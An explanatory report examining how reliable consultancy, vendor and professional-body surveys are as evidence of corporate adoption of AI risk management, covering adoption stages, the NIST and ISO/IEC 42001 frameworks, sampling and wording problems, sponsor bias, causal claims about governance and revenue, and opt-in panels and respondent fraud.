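# How reliable is survey evidence on corporate adoption of AI risk management

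## What it means to adopt AI risk management, and why the figures disagree

AI risk management is what an organisation does to find, reduce and monitor the harms that its artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause or suffer. It is part of AI governance, the wider set of rules, roles and oversight bodies through which an organisation directs its use of AI. Consultancies, software vendors, insurance brokers and professional bodies survey companies about both, and their results differ widely. In 2026 the accounting and consulting firm EY found that 98% of large US public companies had a formal AI governance policy (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). In the same year the insurance broker Gallagher found that 43% of businesses had no formal framework for managing AI risk (Risk & Insurance, 2026, *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind*).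 A 2025 survey by AuditBoard, which sells audit and compliance software, found that 25% of companies had a fully implemented AI governance programme (AI, Data & Analytics Network, *Only a quarter of businesses have a fully implemented AI governance program*).

The three figures (nearly all companies, somewhat over half, and a quarter) conflict less than they seem to, because a policy, a framework and a fully implemented programme are different things, and a company can have a policy for years without the other two. Different kinds of company also answered each survey. Knowing what AI risk management involves inside a single firm helps to separate these causes.

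### The stages of adoption in one bank

A bank might use a statistical model to screen applications for personal loans. The model estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history. The bank lends when the estimate falls below a threshold, and otherwise refuses the loan or passes the application to an underwriter.

The estimates may be too high for people whose finances are unusual but sound, so the bank turns away customers who would have repaid. They may be worse for one ethnic group or one sex without good reason, or become outdated when the economy changes. Underwriters may follow the score instead of using their own judgment. US law also requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons, which is hard if nobody at the bank can explain the score.

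The bank typically starts with a written policy. This might require staff to test every credit model before use, retest it each year, and record every time an underwriter overrides the score. A legal team can draft such a policy in a few weeks, and the board's approval doesn't immediately change any loan decisions. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), describes a similar pattern in its case studies, where companies often have a written policy but no dedicated employees until they decide to make AI central to their strategy.

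Assigned responsibility means that named people have a duty to carry out the policy and the authority to act on what they find. At the bank, one manager is responsible for the loan model, someone outside that manager's team tests it, and a credit risk committee can withdraw it. Companies can easily assign the duty without the authority, but an analyst who notices that refusals have doubled in one district can achieve little if no committee member reads the memo.

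Some survey evidence links clear ownership to better practice. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and scored each on a four-level maturity scale. Those with the clearest ownership averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those with no clearly accountable function. However, both the ownership and the score come from the same respondents' answers, and taking AI risk seriously would probably lead a company both to appoint an owner and to score well.

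The next step is working controls, which are specific measures that prevent, detect or correct failures. Before release, the bank checks the model's estimates against the known outcomes of past loans. Every month an analyst compares approval rates across groups of applicants. A log records each override, and somebody reads the log. These controls work only if staff carry them out and a bad result leads to a change, such as a new threshold or a return to manual decisions.

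Reduced harm is the stage that matters to the applicant and the hardest to observe. It means fewer sound borrowers refused and fewer unexplained gaps between groups. The bank learns whether the people it lent to repay, but never whether the people it refused would have, so it cannot simply count its wrongful refusals. To measure the reduction, it would also have to estimate how many would have occurred without the controls.

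Surveys seldom measure whether AI risk management works. The closest they come is asking about incidents, and their results differ widely. About 8% of organisations in the McKinsey survey reported AI-related incidents. Neely reports a figure of 36% from the EY survey for AI incidents with material negative effects, apparently among companies piloting or deploying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, because a company that monitors its systems well will notice more incidents than one that does not.

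### The two reference frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. This voluntary guidance divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the loan model, governing means setting policy and assigning owners, mapping means writing down whom the model affects and how it could fail, measuring means testing, and managing means deciding what to do about the results. Adoption involves no application, inspection or certificate, so a bank could truthfully say it uses the framework after a one-day workshop or after two years of work.

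ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI and improve that control over time. An independent body can audit a company against the standard and certify it. To be certified, the bank would have to define which activities the system covers, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls and justify any it leaves out, audit itself, and then show its evidence to the outside auditor. A certificate is therefore much easier to check than a company's statement that it follows the NIST framework. However, it covers only the activities the bank chose, which might include the customer chatbot and omit the loan model, and it does not establish that any particular model is fair.

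Neither kind of adoption guarantees the last stage. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined the NIST framework in a setting similar to the bank above. They had an AI model play four roles in a consumer lender, from senior executive to system owner, and apply the framework to three awkward problems. One was an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, where it was unclear what caused the disparity or who was responsible for it. Each role faced each problem with two different systems, a conventional underwriting model and an underwriting assistant built on a large language model. They ran every combination five times, which produced 120 responses.

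The simulated staff could generally turn the framework into tasks for their own roles, but they had trouble getting that work to someone with the power to act on it. The framework also fitted the conventional model better than it fitted the assistant, where much of the risk lies in how far underwriters rely on it. Risk plausibly fell only in responses where the work had improved the lender's ability to govern and the framework fully fitted the system, and meeting both conditions did not guarantee a reduction. An AI model did both the role-play and the scoring, and Simons and Broniatowski did not set out to predict how real bankers behave. Their result illustrates how risk management activity can fail to reduce risk, but it provides no evidence of how often that happens.

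### Five headline figures and the stage each one measures

The table below sets the three figures from the opening beside two others.

| Survey | Headline figure | Stage of adoption | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2026 | 98% have a formal AI governance policy | Written policy | Neely |
| IAPP, 2025 | 77% are "working on" AI governance | No single stage; the work may not yet have produced a policy | Fuelle and Sentinella |
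| Gallagher, 2026 | 43% have no formal AI risk management framework | Written policy, possibly with assigned responsibility | Risk & Insurance |
| McKinsey, 2026 | About 30% reach level three or higher in strategy, governance and controls on AI agents | Policy, responsibility and controls, scored together | McKinsey |
| AuditBoard, 2025 | 25% have a fully implemented AI governance programme | Working controls, in the respondent's own judgment | AI, Data & Analytics Network |

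No row in the table measures whether AI risk management reduced harm. Across the rows, the adoption figure tends to fall as the test of adoption gets stricter, and surveys outside the table fit the same pattern. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026), a survey of chief executives, found that 51% of companies had formalised their approach to AI risk. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders, 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents.

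The widest gap is between two EY surveys. In September 2026, EY found policies at 98% of companies. Less than three months later, it published a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, conducted with Oxford Economics, in which only 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery in place across most or all of their AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). The later survey covered only agents and had a different group of respondents, so the drop from 98% to 6% does not measure how many companies with a policy fail to follow it. But the September survey, which EY (2026) announced under a headline about a governance gap, also suggested that controls lagged behind policies, as 26% of respondents said they could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.

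Differences in the stage of adoption don't fully explain the disagreement, because figures for the same stage also differ. PEX Network, a business media company, surveyed more than 200 professionals and found that 43% of their organisations had an AI governance policy, as reported in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*. EY's figure, also for written policy, is 98%.

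In the PEX survey, 43% of respondents had a policy, 25% were still putting one in place and 29% had none, so the same answers could be reported as 43% with a policy or as 68% with one finished or under way. Gallagher's finding that 43% have no framework does not mean that 57% have one, because Gallagher also reports that less than half of businesses have adopted one. At least 7% therefore belong to neither group. Some of them may be planning a framework, and others may not know whether they have one.

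### Where a survey percentage can go wrong

A published percentage can differ from the true figure because of which companies could have been sampled, which of them replied, what the respondent knew and would admit, and how the respondent understood the question.

The target population is the companies that a figure is meant to describe. For EY's 98%, it is US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. These firms have legal departments and audit committees, so their answers are weak evidence about a haulage company with 80 staff. People can easily drop this qualifier when they quote the number.

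A related mistake is to misread the base of a percentage, the group of respondents it is calculated from. Fuelle and Sentinella report that 77% of all the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, but the share was close to 90% among those already using AI and 30% among those not using it. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of respondents that use AI. In a country where half of companies used AI, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 60%.

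Two reports of the same survey can apply a percentage to different groups. In Neely's summary of the EY survey, 47% admitted that their organisation had bypassed governance to meet a deadline, and this appears to be 47% of the companies piloting or deploying AI agents, which made up 91% of the sample. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, applies the 47% to AI decision-makers in general. With 202 respondents, the narrower reading gives about 86 companies and the broader one about 95. The difference is small only because nearly every company in the sample was piloting or deploying agents.

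Survey results also depend on who replies. People who complete a long questionnaire on AI governance from a professional body for privacy staff are more likely than others to work on AI governance, whatever list the organisers started from. A larger sample would not fix this, because it reduces only the error due to chance, which is already modest. In a random sample of 202 companies, chance would rarely move a percentage by more than seven points in either direction, far less than the 73-point gap between EY's figure and AuditBoard's.

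Respondents may also not know the answer, or may prefer a flattering one. AuditBoard surveyed more than 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network, 92% were confident in their view of how outside suppliers' AI was used, but only two-thirds said their organisation carried out formal AI risk assessments of those suppliers. Some must therefore have been confident without a formal assessment. However, almost half of EY's respondents admitted that governance had been bypassed, which suggests that senior people will admit to some failings, at least when a survey presents them as common.

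Finally, respondents may interpret the same question differently. US bank supervisors issued guidance on testing and controlling models in 2011, long before "AI governance" became a standard survey topic. A bank that has applied this guidance strictly to its loan model might say that it has no AI governance policy, because the relevant document has another name. A retailer that has sent its staff two pages on the use of chatbots might say that it does have a policy. Both answers would be honest, but the survey would count only the retailer as having AI governance, even though the bank has stricter controls.

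### Who uses the figures

The choice of figure matters most when a decision depends on how much companies already do. A legislator considering whether to make AI risk management compulsory could take EY's 98% as evidence that requiring a policy would change almost nothing, or AuditBoard's 25% as evidence that requiring a full programme would be costly for most firms and is badly needed. Regulators can use such numbers to choose which industries to inspect first. A company director who learns that half of other boards have done nothing may feel less urgency. Forecasters need an estimate of how many companies have working controls to predict the likely number of AI failures, and a figure for written policies will make them too optimistic.

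These readers get the figures from news reports. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reported that 75% of boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% had not set expectations for AI governance and 46% had not built AI risk into their oversight. The figures came from a survey of 950 senior business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton in February and March 2026.

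Professional advisers also repeat survey figures. CMS, an international law firm, gave readers interested in AI insurance results that match Gallagher's, including the three leading perceived threats at 57%, 56% and 55%. It also told them that fewer than half of businesses have formal AI risk frameworks or incident response plans. An insurer could reasonably conclude that it should ask each applicant about its framework. But to set a premium, it would need to know whether companies with a framework suffer smaller losses, and it cannot learn that from the percentage of companies that say they have one.

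## Consultancy and vendor surveys: what they report and who pays for them

Most of the firms that publish figures on AI risk management also sell things that the figures help promote. Gallagher arranges insurance, AuditBoard sells compliance software, and EY, PwC and McKinsey sell advice. Each sponsor therefore has a reason to choose questions and emphasize results that suit it, though this doesn't make its figures wrong.

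### Who answered the surveys

Senior managers at large companies answer most of these surveys. EY (2025) surveyed 975 C-suite leaders in 21 countries. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders at director level or above. Grant Thornton surveyed 950 executives and people who report directly to them for its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026). The table lists these alongside five surveys with a similar purpose.

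| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | Main result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, September 2026 | 202 senior AI decision-makers at large US public companies | Published September 2026 | 98% have a formal policy; 26% cannot detect unauthorised AI agents | Audits, assurance, advice |
| EY, October 2025 | 975 C-suite leaders with some responsibility for AI | Summer 2025 | On average, seven of ten "responsible AI" measures in place | Audits, assurance, advice |
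| McKinsey, 2026 | Staff responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment, at about 500 organisations | December 2025 to January 2026 | Average maturity of 2.3 on a four-level scale | Consulting |
| PwC, 2025 | 310 US business leaders | 26 September to 2 October 2025 | 61% put their organisation in one of the two most advanced stages | Audits, advice |
| Grant Thornton, 2026 | 950 US executives and their direct reports | 23 February to 18 March 2026 | 78% lack strong confidence that they could pass an AI governance audit | Audits, tax services, advice |
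| Gallagher, 2026 | More than 1,200 businesses worldwide | Published by April 2026 | 43% have no formal AI risk framework | Insurance broking, risk advice |
| AuditBoard, 2025 | More than 400 risk, compliance and audit professionals | Published 2025 | 25% have a fully implemented programme | Compliance software |
| IAPP, 2025 | More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories | Spring 2024 | 77% are working on AI governance | Membership, training, certification |

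The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* uses survey answers from spring 2024, so anyone who quotes the 77% in late 2026 is relying on answers more than two years old. The IAPP's commercial partner was Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and supplied one of the report's two lead authors. The report also quotes Credo AI's chief executive.

Descriptions of the same sample can also conflict. According to Neely, the companies in EY's September 2026 survey were valued above a billion dollars, while EconoTimes gives the threshold as a billion dollars in annual revenue. These criteria select different companies, since a young software company with $300 million in sales might be valued at $3 billion, and a food distributor with $2 billion in sales might be worth only $500 million.

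The main text of EY's October 2025 release dates the fieldwork to August and September 2025 and counts 11 executive roles, but the methods note gives July and August and counts ten. The release says that organisations had adopted seven of ten measures on average, while EY (2025), the version its Romanian office published, says seven of nine, which would raise the average from 70% to 78%. These discrepancies don't change the broad picture, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers thoroughly.

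A survey's eligibility rules can determine part of its result in advance. Every respondent to EY's 2025 survey had some responsibility for AI, and McKinsey's respondents had direct responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. A company in which nobody has such a role could not have entered either sample, so neither survey can show how many companies have assigned responsibility for AI, the second stage of adoption.

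Grant Thornton set a quota for each industry, with 50 respondents from banking and 100 from each of nine others, including asset management and private equity. Asset management and private equity together make up 21% of the sample, far more than their share of US companies, while healthcare and retail have no category of their own. The quotas let Grant Thornton publish a separate result for each industry, which it says it will do. But its overall 78% is an average over ten chosen industries and doesn't describe US business as a whole.

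The mix of job titles has a similar effect. In the Grant Thornton survey, 39% of chief information and technology officers thought their workforce was fully ready to adopt AI, compared with 7% of chief operating officers. The overall figure was 12%, and it would have been higher if Grant Thornton had recruited more technology chiefs and fewer people from operations, of whom there were 390.

### How a gap and a payoff both help to sell

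A large gap between AI use and AI oversight helps to sell remedies. EY's headline for its September 2026 survey was about a governance gap, and EY also published an article on the survey in the assurance section of its website. In that article, *AI governance has entered its next phase*, Jackson and McLain (2026) promise to help readers close what they call a confidence gap. McLain leads EY's work on AI in technology risk for the Americas and is deputy leader for AI in its assurance practice there. A company that can't detect unauthorised AI agents has an obvious reason to buy assurance, which means independent checking. The survey also found that formal assurance reviews usually uncovered problems.

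Grant Thornton ends its survey page with a five-question self-assessment. Two of the questions are whether a company's leaders share a definition of AI success, risk and accountability, and whether the company can consistently measure returns across all its AI projects. A single "no" places the company in what Grant Thornton calls the "AI proof gap". Few companies could honestly answer yes to all five, so nearly every reader is a possible client.

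EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) covers two surveys by software vendors. IBM found that 77% of technology executives thought AI adoption had outpaced governance. OneTrust, which sells privacy and governance software, found that 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one project. The first finding suggests too little governance and the second too much, but a company with either problem could be persuaded to buy software that makes governance faster.

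A governance gap doesn't always persuade a finance director, who may want to know what the company would get for its money. Surveys therefore also describe "leaders", companies with good governance and better results. McKinsey writes that spending on responsible AI "is not a tax on innovation", and PwC describes it as a driver of business value.

EY used both approaches within four months, in two waves of one survey. In June 2025, EY (2025) led with a gap between AI use and governance. It reported that 72% of executives said their organisations had integrated and scaled AI in most or all initiatives, but that only a third of companies had the protocols needed to meet every part of EY's own responsible AI framework. In October, EY linked better governance to better business outcomes in its headline and reported that companies had adopted an average of seven out of ten measures.

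The two findings are compatible, because if every company had seven of ten measures, the average would be seven and no company would have all ten. EY could have written either headline from either kind of result.

Sponsors' bias is hard to correct because a sponsor may gain from a high figure for policies, a low figure for controls and a wide gap between leaders and the rest. Readers therefore cannot adjust every figure in the same direction. The bias is likely to be greatest in the choice of headlines and comparisons, and may have less effect on answers to plain questions, such as whether a company has a written policy.

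### Grant Thornton's 78% and the answer scale

Grant Thornton asked executives how confident they were that their organisation could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days. In its report, 78% "lack strong confidence", but in its press release, *A widening 'AI proof gap' is emerging* (2026), the same 78% "lack full confidence". These claims differ, because somebody could easily have strong confidence without full confidence.

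The report also gives results for people who were "very confident", so the 78% probably covers everyone who chose any lower answer. Grant Thornton's survey page and release don't show how the 78% divides, so the following split is invented. Suppose that 22% were very confident, 45% were somewhat confident and 33% were not confident. Grant Thornton could then use the same answers to report either that 78% lacked strong confidence or that 67% were at least somewhat confident.

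The question is also hard to answer. No single AI governance audit applies to all companies, so each respondent had to imagine one. The 90-day limit adds uncertainty, because a company with sound controls might still doubt that it could assemble the paperwork in time.

Later retellings dropped these qualifications. Intelligibberish's blog post *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026) treated a lack of strong confidence as certain failure. Grant Thornton did something similar in its own report, writing that companies with fully integrated AI are ten times more likely to pass an audit. In its survey, 74% of respondents at those companies were very confident of passing, against 7% at companies still piloting AI, but nobody had audited either group. The small print of the press release says that "audit" is conceptual and doesn't refer to an actual audit.

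Grant Thornton also reports that none of the 28 respondents at the earliest stage of AI use was very confident, and concludes that proof at this stage is "nonexistent". A sample of 28 is too small to support that conclusion. If the true share were 7%, as it was among companies piloting AI, a random sample of that size would include no very confident respondents about 13% of the time.

McKinsey grouped answers in a similarly unhelpful way. It reports that confidence in how organisations respond to AI incidents has declined, and that almost 60% of respondents who had experienced incidents held "satisfactory or negative views" of the response. Most people would count a satisfactory response as a success. The sample is also small. About 8% of roughly 500 organisations reported incidents, so the 60% is about 24 of around 40 respondents.

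### PwC's contrast between 78% and 35%

PwC grouped respondents by the stage they said their organisation had reached with responsible AI, then asked how effective the organisation was at eight practices. Of the 86 respondents in the "strategic" group, 78% said their organisation was very effective at defining and communicating its priorities, compared with 35% of the 65 in the less advanced "training" group.

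For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. This gives:

- 78% of 86 people: plus or minus about 9 points
- 35% of 65 people: plus or minus about 12 points
- the 43-point difference between them: plus or minus about 15 points, or a range from 28 to 58

This is the best case, because the formula assumes a random sample, and people who volunteer for surveys are not one. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

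The more serious weakness is that the same person supplied both of PwC's ratings, as with McKinsey's link between clear ownership and maturity scores. The comparison shows that respondents were consistent, but PwC had no outside measure of whether the advanced companies were more effective.

PwC also chose a favourable pair of numbers to quote. Their ratio is 2.2, while PwC says that across the eight practices the strategic group was roughly 1.5 to 2 times as likely as the training group to rate itself effective. The comparison leaves out the 102 respondents in the "embedded" stage, who are among the more advanced companies, and the 57 or so at the earliest stage, who don't appear in the chart.

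### Whether better governance raises revenue

Several sponsors say or imply that governance improves business results. EY reports in its October 2025 release that respondents whose companies monitor AI in real time were 34% more likely to see improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to see improved cost savings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, in the same survey, companies with defined responsible AI principles experienced 30% fewer risks. The trade press stated the link more firmly, as in GRC Report's headline *EY Finds Responsible AI Governance Is Paying Off for Business*.

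EY's release says companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report a boost in revenue growth, but it doesn't give the two percentages behind that ratio. Overall, 54% of respondents reported a boost. If half the companies had real-time monitoring, about 62% of those with it and 46% of those without it would have reported one. That is a substantial difference, but one person at each company reported both the monitoring and the revenue growth in a single questionnaire.

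Optimism alone could produce a difference of this size. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 executives, monitoring has no effect on revenue at any of their companies. Half the executives are hopeful by temperament, and of these 80% say they have real-time monitoring and 75% say AI has raised revenue. The other half are sceptical, and the shares are 40% and 35%. Within each half, the two answers are independent.

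Of the 600 executives who report monitoring, 370 (62%) also report higher revenue, compared with 180 (45%) of the 400 who report no monitoring. Monitoring would appear to make revenue growth 37% more likely, although it has no effect in this example. Nobody knows how much of EY's result comes from optimism, but the example shows that a result like EY's could arise even if governance had no effect.

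Grant Thornton's evidence compares companies by how far they have adopted AI, not by their governance. It reports that 58% of companies with fully integrated AI had AI-driven revenue growth, against 15% of those still piloting it. A company that is only testing AI has had little chance to earn anything from it, whatever its governance. Companies with integrated AI were also more confident about passing an audit, and from this Grant Thornton concludes in a heading of its report that "Governance delivers performance", although its press release warns readers not to interpret the correlations as evidence of causation. It describes the two groups as "the same organizations at different stages of the same journey", but it surveyed different organisations at one point in time.

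PwC reports that 58% of executives say responsible AI initiatives improve return on investment and efficiency. But the question under the chart asked what respondents thought were "the biggest benefits organizations can gain" from responsible AI and governance, so an executive could choose return on investment without having seen any return.

McKinsey found that organisations spending 25 million dollars or more on responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to report that AI had added more than 5% to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a measure of operating profit). Wealth could also explain this pattern. Spending 25 million dollars would take 5% of revenue at a company with 500 million dollars in revenue, but 0.05% at one with 50 billion. The biggest spenders are therefore likely to be very large companies, which can also afford better data, more engineers and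 more ambitious AI projects.

McKinsey's general AI survey has the same weakness. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, questioned 1,719 people and picked out 92 "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. They said their organisations were working to reduce more AI risks than others were. But they were also more than three times as likely to be using AI agents at scale in most business functions, so they had more risks to reduce. Because McKinsey chose the group by its results, it can't tell whether companies with the same habits but poor results are common.

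The year-on-year figures give the claim little support. McKinsey's average score for responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between 2025 and 2026. In the general survey, the share of companies crediting AI with any contribution to EBIT stayed at about 37%, and the share of high performers at about 6%. The maturity scores and the general survey figures come from different samples, and a year may be too short for governance to affect profit. McKinsey also added a fifth dimension, controls on AI agents, to the 2026 maturity model, so the two scores may not cover the same things.

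The December 2026 survey by EY and Oxford Economics, an economic research firm, suggests another way a correlation between controls and benefits could arise. Of the 6% with full controls on their AI agents (about 105 people), 64% named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit, against 39% of the rest. They were also more willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval (54% against 33%). Companies that delegate more work to agents might save more time for that reason alone. But good controls may have made the delegation safe, in which case governance did contribute to the savings. EconoTimes states that the results don't show that the controls caused the savings.

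The IAPP similarly admits that, although organisations that use AI are more likely to have governance programmes, its survey doesn't show which came first. Yet the same report's executive summary opens by stating that AI governance "has proved its value to organizations".

To show that governance affects company results, a study would need three things these surveys lack. It would have to follow the same companies over time, starting before some of them improved their governance. It would need evidence of governance that doesn't depend on one person's opinion, such as test records or dated approvals. It would also have to take the results from a separate source, ideally audited accounts. Researchers could then compare the change in results at companies that adopted new controls with the change over the same period at similar companies that did not.

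Even this comparison could mislead, because companies that choose to improve their governance may be better managed in other ways. A new law that applied only above a certain company size would help, because researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold, which should otherwise be similar. An experiment would be stronger still, with an insurer or a regulator offering a free governance programme to a random half of the companies that applied and comparing the two halves two years later. If half of companies normally improve on some measure, researchers would need about 1,600 companies in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 55%.

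A large firm could run a cheaper version internally by choosing at random which of its AI projects received the new controls first.

McKinsey already has some of the data needed for a study over time. Tinkoff and colleagues mention that 552 people answered the general survey in both 2025 and 2026, and they used this group to check their findings about jobs. The same people's answers could show whether organisations that started to manage more risks in 2025 reported larger gains in 2026. This would establish whether the risk management or the gains came first, although the group would include only about 33 high performers at the usual rate of 6%, and the gains would still be self-reported.

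### What research on sponsorship suggests

Medicine has the best evidence on how a sponsor's interest affects published findings. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues systematically summarised research comparing drug and device studies that industry had paid for with studies it had not. The industry-sponsored studies had favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. They were no worse on most standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

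That last finding applies well to the surveys here. Grant Thornton's small print and headings are inconsistent about causation, as are the IAPP's caveat and the first line of its summary. The review also suggests that a sponsor can influence a result without falsifying data, for example by choosing what to compare and what to publish. Survey sponsors have the same freedom, and probably more, because nobody requires them to register their questions in advance or publish every answer.

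The size of the sponsorship effect in drug studies doesn't apply to consultancy surveys. A drug company nearly always gains if its drug appears to work, whereas a consultancy can gain from good or bad survey results. Lundh and colleagues could also compare sponsored studies with many independent ones, but independent surveys of AI risk management are too scarce for anyone to calculate how much a sponsor changes the typical figure.

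### The case for using these surveys

One advantage of these surveys is speed. EY published its results on 8 October 2025, within weeks of collecting the answers. AI agents have gone from a novelty to a common business tool in about two years, so a slower survey could describe a situation that no longer exists.

Many of the surveys are also repeated regularly. McKinsey has asked about companies' use of AI since 2017, and Gallagher's survey is in its third year, according to Risk & Insurance. A biased survey can still show change if the bias, the wording and the kind of respondent stay the same. If sponsors exaggerate by about the same amount each year, the difference between two years may be roughly right even though the figure for each year is too high.

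Consultancy and vendor surveys also reach people whom academics and officials struggle to question. Tinkoff and colleagues got answers from 654 C-level executives who use AI in their own work. Official statisticians often count the companies that use AI but seldom ask whether anyone can switch off a malfunctioning agent, or whether a manager skipped a review to meet a deadline.

The best reason to trust these surveys is that their sponsors publish answers that embarrass respondents. Gonzalez made EY's finding on bypassed governance the main point of an article for compliance officers. But such answers may still suit the sponsor, since evidence that companies bypass their own rules is useful to a firm that sells assurance. Findings that go against the sponsor's interests deserve more trust. For example, the IAPP, which sells training and certification, reported that only 13% of respondents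 named a lack of professional training or certification among their difficulties in delivering AI governance.

Intelligibberish also defends Grant Thornton's figures by comparing them with results from ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, and the security company Trend Micro. It argues that consistency across different populations and methods makes the individual numbers harder to dismiss. This would be a good argument if the surveys' errors were independent, but all three rely on what respondents say about their own organisations, and all three sponsors sell something that a governance gap makes more attractive. Their agreement rules out chance as an explanation, but not a shared bias.

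### What a methods note should disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey, who conducted it, how they found the respondents, when the interviews took place, the exact wording of questions and answers, and any weighting (counting some answers more than others so that the sample better resembles the population). A survey of companies should also disclose the size of the companies, the job level of the respondents and the base of every percentage.

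All five surveys in the next table give a sample size and at least an approximate date. They differ more in how many of the other details needed to judge the results they report.

| Survey | Outside field firm | How respondents were found | Question wording | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, October 2025 | None named | Not stated | Not in the release | More than $1 billion in revenue |
| McKinsey, 2026 | None named | Not stated | Not in the article's text | Not stated |
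| PwC, 2025 | None named | Not stated | Printed under the charts | "A range", with no figures |
| Grant Thornton, 2026 | None named | Not stated | Not on the survey page | Not stated |
| IAPP, 2025 | None; the IAPP ran the survey | Not stated | Printed for some questions | Breakdown by revenue and staff |

The most damaging omission is how PwC recruited its respondents. It completed its 310 interviews in seven days, which would be difficult with a random list of US companies but easy with a pool of people who had already agreed to take surveys. PwC doesn't say which it used, so readers can't tell whom the 310 respondents represent.

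Hiring an outside research firm does not guarantee a good survey. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted among 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than 500 million dollars in revenue. The chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy, supplied the commentary. The main finding was that 87% said their organisation needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Almost any manager could agree with that, even one whose controls are already good.

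Subgroup sample sizes matter most when a firm adapts a global survey for a local market. Frontier Enterprise's *Push for responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* reports that 90% of Singapore respondents to EY's 2025 survey had seen efficiency and productivity gains, against 79% globally. The article puts the Singapore sample at only 30 people, so the 11-point gap represents about three respondents.

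PwC discloses its question wording and bases more fully than the others, so readers can see that its figure on return on investment measures opinion about possible benefits. Grant Thornton does not report the number of people who chose each answer behind its 78%, though this would take only one line.

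## Who ends up in the sample: opt-in panels, random samples and compulsory questionnaires

How a survey finds its respondents affects its reliability more than how many people answer, but most consultancies and software vendors don't say how they found theirs. Commercial surveys of managers usually draw on opt-in panels, which are pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, normally for a reward. Official statisticians more often pick companies at random from a list of all those they want to describe. A few regulators can oblige companies to answer.

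### How a research firm finds 500 executives

A consultancy that wants to survey 500 executives typically hires a research firm to find them. The consultancy specifies who qualifies, for example directors and above at companies with at least 5,000 staff, and may set quotas, such as 100 people from each of five industries. The research firm invites members of its own panel and may buy more respondents from other panels. Screening questions on job title, company size and responsibility for AI remove people who don't qualify. When a quota is full, the firm turns away everyone else in that category, and it stops once it has 500 completed questionnaires.

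Nobody can calculate a meaningful response rate for an opt-in panel survey. People who never joined a panel had no chance of taking part, and the sponsor doesn't learn how the members who ignored the invitation differ from those who accepted it.

In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Gary Langer (2026) describes what panel companies said about their methods. One said it recruited members "by invitation", which included a banner advertisement on a social media site. A sales representative for another, which had 250,000 members, recommended paying respondents at least $8 an hour, or 67 cents for a five-minute survey. Panels of executives generally pay more, but higher pay also gives people more reason to invent a job title.

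Many panels also use routers, software that sends each person to one of several surveys based on their first few answers. A router might send a manager who handles both cybersecurity and AI to a cybersecurity survey that is short of people, and the AI survey would lose managers with both duties. Langer points out that clients generally can't see this happening.

A probability sample requires a list of the target population, such as a government register of employers. Statisticians select companies from the list at random, often giving large companies a higher chance because there are few of them. Staff chase the selected companies for a reply and don't replace reluctant companies with willing ones. The statisticians then reduce the weight of the large companies' answers to compensate for their higher chance of selection. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*,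 compares such a sample to a spoonful of soup, which is enough to judge a pot of any size if the cook has stirred it well.

### False and automated respondents

Some panel members are not who they say they are. US prosecutors charged eight people over a scheme that billed $10 million for fraudulent survey data. Langer reports that, according to the prosecutors, senior leaders at the research firm Op4G, later called Slice, had data fabricated between 2014 and 2024 to raise revenue. Some defendants recruited people, known as "ants", to pose as genuine respondents for a small fee. At least three men have pleaded guilty.

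Bad samples can also mislead honest sponsors. In 2024 the polling company YouGov ran a survey for the Bible Society, a British charity, that appeared to show more young adults going to church. YouGov later found that fraudulent respondents in the most important groups had moved the key result by a few points. The Bible Society said that, as a client, it had no access to YouGov's checks and had relied on the company's assurances. A consultancy that commissions a survey of AI governance usually has to rely on the polling company in the same way.

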